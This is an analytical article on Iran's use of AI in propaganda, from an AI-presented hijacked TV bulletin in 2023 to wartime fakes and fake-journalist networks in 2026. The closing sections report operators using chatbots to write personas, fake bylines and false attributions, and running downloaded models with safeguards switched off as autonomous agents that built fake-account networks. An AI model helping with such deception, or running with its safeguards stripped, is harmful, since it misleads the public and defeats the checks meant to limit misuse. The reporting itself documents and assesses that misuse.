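Microsoft and the FBI attributed only the presenter to AI. Neither named the software or said whether it produced the face, the voice or both. The garbled English of the warning screen suggests that no chatbot wrote or corrected that text, though one could have written the script, since ChatGPT had been available for a year.

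For Humanity publicised the hijacking by posting clips on Telegram, which required no AI. The AI-generated anchor did give journalists a better story, and VOA mentioned the AI in its headline. But a television hijacking in Dubai would have been news anyway, so it is hard to tell how much extra coverage the anchor generated.

The joint advisory lists four AI services the group has used: Remini to enhance photographs, Voicemod and Murf AI to alter voices, and Appy Pie to generate images. The agencies presented the anchor as part of the same "greater ASA effort" to use AI, but they did not say that the group used any of the four to make it. One of the voice services could have supplied the newsreader's voice. None of the four, as the agencies describe them, animates a talking face, so the hackers probably used another tool for that. All four are commercial products, which suggests that the group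 was buying ready-made AI.

### Television without AI, and AI without television

Other hackers have taken over television without AI. In March 2023, hackers interrupted television and radio stations in several Russian regions with a false air-raid alert that told people to take shelter. Cotton Sandstorm's own most similar operations, the synagogue displays of October 2023 and the attempt on French video screens in July 2024, are not known to have used an AI presenter either. The hackers prepared photomontages for the French screens instead, which suggests that the AI anchor was not essential to the group's method.

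AI anchors have drawn far fewer viewers without a hijacked channel. In February 2023 the research company Graphika documented a pro-Chinese operation that had used commercial avatar software to generate presenters for an invented broadcaster, "Wolf News". The videos were spread through fake social media accounts and drew a few hundred views at most.

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, said that AI helps propagandists write more and translate better but does not solve their main difficulty, which is distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Without a credible way to put content in front of people, he said, "you're going to struggle getting it across." The December hijackers got around this by breaking into a service that people were already watching.

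Newer evidence supports this. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reviews influence operations that the company had shut down over the previous eight months. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The material reached the most real people when state media distributed it, including on radio and global television. Anthropic catches some operations before they have time to build an audience, so they look less successful than they might have become. Still, the pattern fits the hijacking well, since that operation also reached its audience through television.

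### How much did the anchor matter?

The AI newsreader arguably helped the hackers. A human presenter would have needed good English and a willingness to appear, and anyone who recognised that person could have exposed the group. An AI-generated presenter avoids this risk, costs little and can read a new script in another language within minutes. A newsreader with a ticker also looks like television news, so someone who had been watching BBC News might watch it for a few seconds longer than a page of text.

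These advantages were probably smaller in practice. A voice-over or on-screen text would have hidden the hackers just as well as a synthetic face. All the published quotations from the broadcast are in English, so there is no sign that the hackers used the software's other languages. Both viewers who spoke to Khaleej Times recognised the anchor as AI, and the hackers had announced themselves before it spoke, so the bulletin is very unlikely to have passed for the BBC.

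No one measured whether the broadcast changed anyone's opinion of the war, either. The pictures might have made viewers more sympathetic to Palestinians, or more hostile to their cause because someone had forced the images on a family watching a quiz show. The AI anchor probably added more to the operation's fame than to its effect on viewers.

### Was it a first?

Tears of War is the hardest case to reconcile with Microsoft's claim that the hijacking was the first Iranian operation with AI as a "key component", because its banners carried a picture of Netanyahu that was probably AI-generated.

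The claim can be defended if AI counts as a key component whenever it delivers the message, as the anchor did by reading out the bulletin. Microsoft may have meant something like that. One could also argue that the picture was only an illustration and that an ordinary photograph would have served the banners just as well. But by that stricter test the anchor was not a key component either, because the hijacking would have worked without it.

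The claim would be false if it covered other countries. Wolf News used AI anchors for state-aligned propaganda at least ten months earlier. A synthetic speaker had also appeared on hacked broadcasts in June 2023, when hackers made television and radio stations in Russian regions near Ukraine carry a fake address in which Vladimir Putin appeared to declare martial law and a general mobilisation. Many news outlets called it a deepfake, which was correct in that case.

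The December 2023 hijacking may still have been the first to put an invented AI newsreader on other people's television channels, as no earlier example has come to light. If so, the advance was modest, because it combined two techniques that other groups had already used.

In April 2024 Microsoft reported that a group linked to the Chinese Communist Party had also used AI anchors, in videos around Taiwan's presidential election that January. The group made the anchors with CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. Microsoft thought such AI content was still doing little to sway audiences.

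### Does AI-made propaganda persuade people?

The best evidence from a real state-backed campaign concerns written articles. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with ties to Russia that had begun using AI to help produce its stories. After adopting AI, the site published more articles on a broader range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

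The study therefore found that output increased without becoming less persuasive. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Christakis and colleagues, 2025) likewise states that AI tools can expand propaganda output without making it less credible.

Little of this applies to the television hijacking. The hackers needed one bulletin, so being able to produce hundreds would not have helped them much. Reading an article on what looks like an ordinary news site is also very different from watching an AI anchor after a notice from hackers. The notice might make viewers distrust what follows, or the shock might make them remember it. Testing the anchor's effect would require showing people a similar interruption with and without the anchor and comparing their views afterwards, which no one appears to have done.

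Even for ordinary online campaigns, the effect on public opinion is uncertain. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta accepted that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign propaganda, but treated its influence on public opinion as an open question.

### From fake commenters to wartime propaganda

After the hijacking, Iranian operatives used AI for more routine work. One example is a network that probably works for Iran, known in the security industry as Storm-2035. OpenAI banned its accounts in August 2024, but the operators came back, and OpenAI banned more accounts the following year. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), the operators wrote instructions to ChatGPT in Persian and had it write batches of short comments in English and Spanish. X accounts posing as local residents then posted the comments, which were about politics in the United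 States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela.

Iran's use of AI became much more visible when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. The fullest account is *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), published in July by the security company Recorded Future. Its analysts concluded that AI had made Iran's existing methods faster and larger in scale without changing the doctrine behind them. Under that doctrine, a militarily weaker country relies on cheap, deniable methods to increase its enemies' losses. The analysts thought AI had helped Iran most with propaganda.

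Their best-known example is a series of Lego-style videos, set to rap songs with AI-generated voices, that mock Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu. A representative of Explosive Media, the group that makes them, said AI allows it to finish a two-minute video in about 24 hours, fast enough to respond to the previous day's news.

Iran's diplomatic accounts also posted AI-generated memes, including a video of Jesus slapping Trump. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that monitors extremism and disinformation, cited by Recorded Future, these accounts drew nearly one billion views and 22 million likes in 50 days. That was 30 times their level before the war.

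One person can account for many views, and the war itself must also have sent many people to Iranian accounts, just as traffic to Iranian state news sites rose in October 2023. The view count therefore cannot show how much of the increase came from AI. It does show that Iran could reach a very large audience without hacking anything, through accounts that openly belonged to its government.

It is less clear who was behind the Lego videos. Explosive Media describes itself as independent and student-run, but a representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer". News outlets controlled by the IRGC reposted the videos almost immediately. Some early ones carried what looked like the watermark of a cultural foundation with IRGC ties, though the group said the words were only the videos' title. Recorded Future found no proof that the state made the videos, but judged that it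 very probably hired or co-opted groups like this one. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, so "Iranian propaganda" in 2026 can refer to work that the state bought or merely promoted.

Other material was meant to deceive. In the first two weeks of the war, AI-generated images and videos showed missile strikes on Tel Aviv that had not happened, captured American soldiers, and burning American bases in the Gulf. After Iran claimed on 1 March to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, a synthetic video of the ship on fire circulated online. The security company Cyabra found 47 fake accounts whose AI videos of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families had more than 40 million views. Hundreds of the videos seemed to come from two or three prompts.

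The fakes also made genuine pictures easier to dismiss. A New York Times photographer's pictures confirmed that some pro-government crowds in Tehran were real, but some people online rejected even those pictures as AI-generated.

Storm-2035 was also still active. Within 24 hours of the first strikes, its accounts switched from subjects such as Scottish independence to open support for the Iranian government. It kept operating after Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed many of its accounts early in 2026.

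Other researchers agree with Recorded Future that most of this was familiar. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, discussed Iran's AI images alongside its older use of fake news sites, hacking and internet shutdowns. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS of how Iranian narratives spread on the social network Bluesky, also describes a "familiar asymmetric playbook". But Recorded Future's analysts warned that Iran's internet blackouts left large gaps in what outsiders could observe, so they may have missed newer methods.

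### What the AI companies found in late 2026

Anthropic's September report describes three Claude accounts that it traced to people working in or for Iranian state propaganda institutions, including the culture ministry's Islamic Culture and Communications Organization. Claude is not available in Iran, so the users hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they revealed who they worked for and their job titles in their conversations with the model.

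They used Claude mostly for office work. It drafted campaign plans, operating manuals, sets of invented personas and lists of targets, and turned government bulletins into posts in six languages, with plans for 20. During the war, one user had it attribute false claims to Western research institutions such as RAND and Brookings. Anthropic saw some of the material on channels sympathetic to the IRGC on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app, where the audience was mainly domestic. The company did not connect any of this to Cotton Sandstorm.

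The same report describes AI presenters used against the Iranian government. A network that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled opposition group, animated synthetic speakers, gave them Persian voices and made them look like average Iranians. The network hid that they were AI-generated. These presenters were more deceptive than the one in the UAE, because they depended on viewers taking them for real people.

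In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed an Iranian operation that the company named "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and offered their articles to small and medium-sized news sites. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that OpenAI found almost 100 articles across roughly a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, and that the pace increased after the war began. Instagram's own data placed the account of one "American freelance writer", Ervin B. Hoskins, in Iran.

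The operators used ChatGPT to check and revise the articles and to write the cover letters to editors, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). They also used it to write social media comments that portrayed Iran as the victim of American aggression and warned that Israel could not be relied on, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

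Bogus Bylines resembles the television hijacking more than the Lego videos do, because its operators also reached an audience that someone else had built. The hackers broke into a streaming service, while the invented journalists persuaded editors to publish their work. AI was more useful for the second approach, since editors judge unknown writers by their articles and covering letters, which AI can make fluent and polite. But the articles appeared in only a dozen minor outlets over 15 months, and publication does not show that many people read them.

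Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor only their own models and ban only their own users. Propagandists can avoid this monitoring and the bans by downloading a model and running it themselves. In September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in The New York Times (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*) that Iran, China and groups in Israel had done this with freely available Chinese models. The operators built hundreds of AI agents, programs that can use software and complete tasks on their own. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

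The reporters' sources, unnamed American officials and security researchers, called the campaigns crude. If their account is right, the change in method is larger than anything in Recorded Future's report two months earlier. In December 2023, as far as anyone knows, software read the script and people did everything else. The agents in the newer campaigns handled every stage, including distribution, which Nimmo had described as the hard part. But opening an account is much easier than finding an audience for it, and a new fake account starts with no followers, whereas the hijacked streaming services already had viewers.
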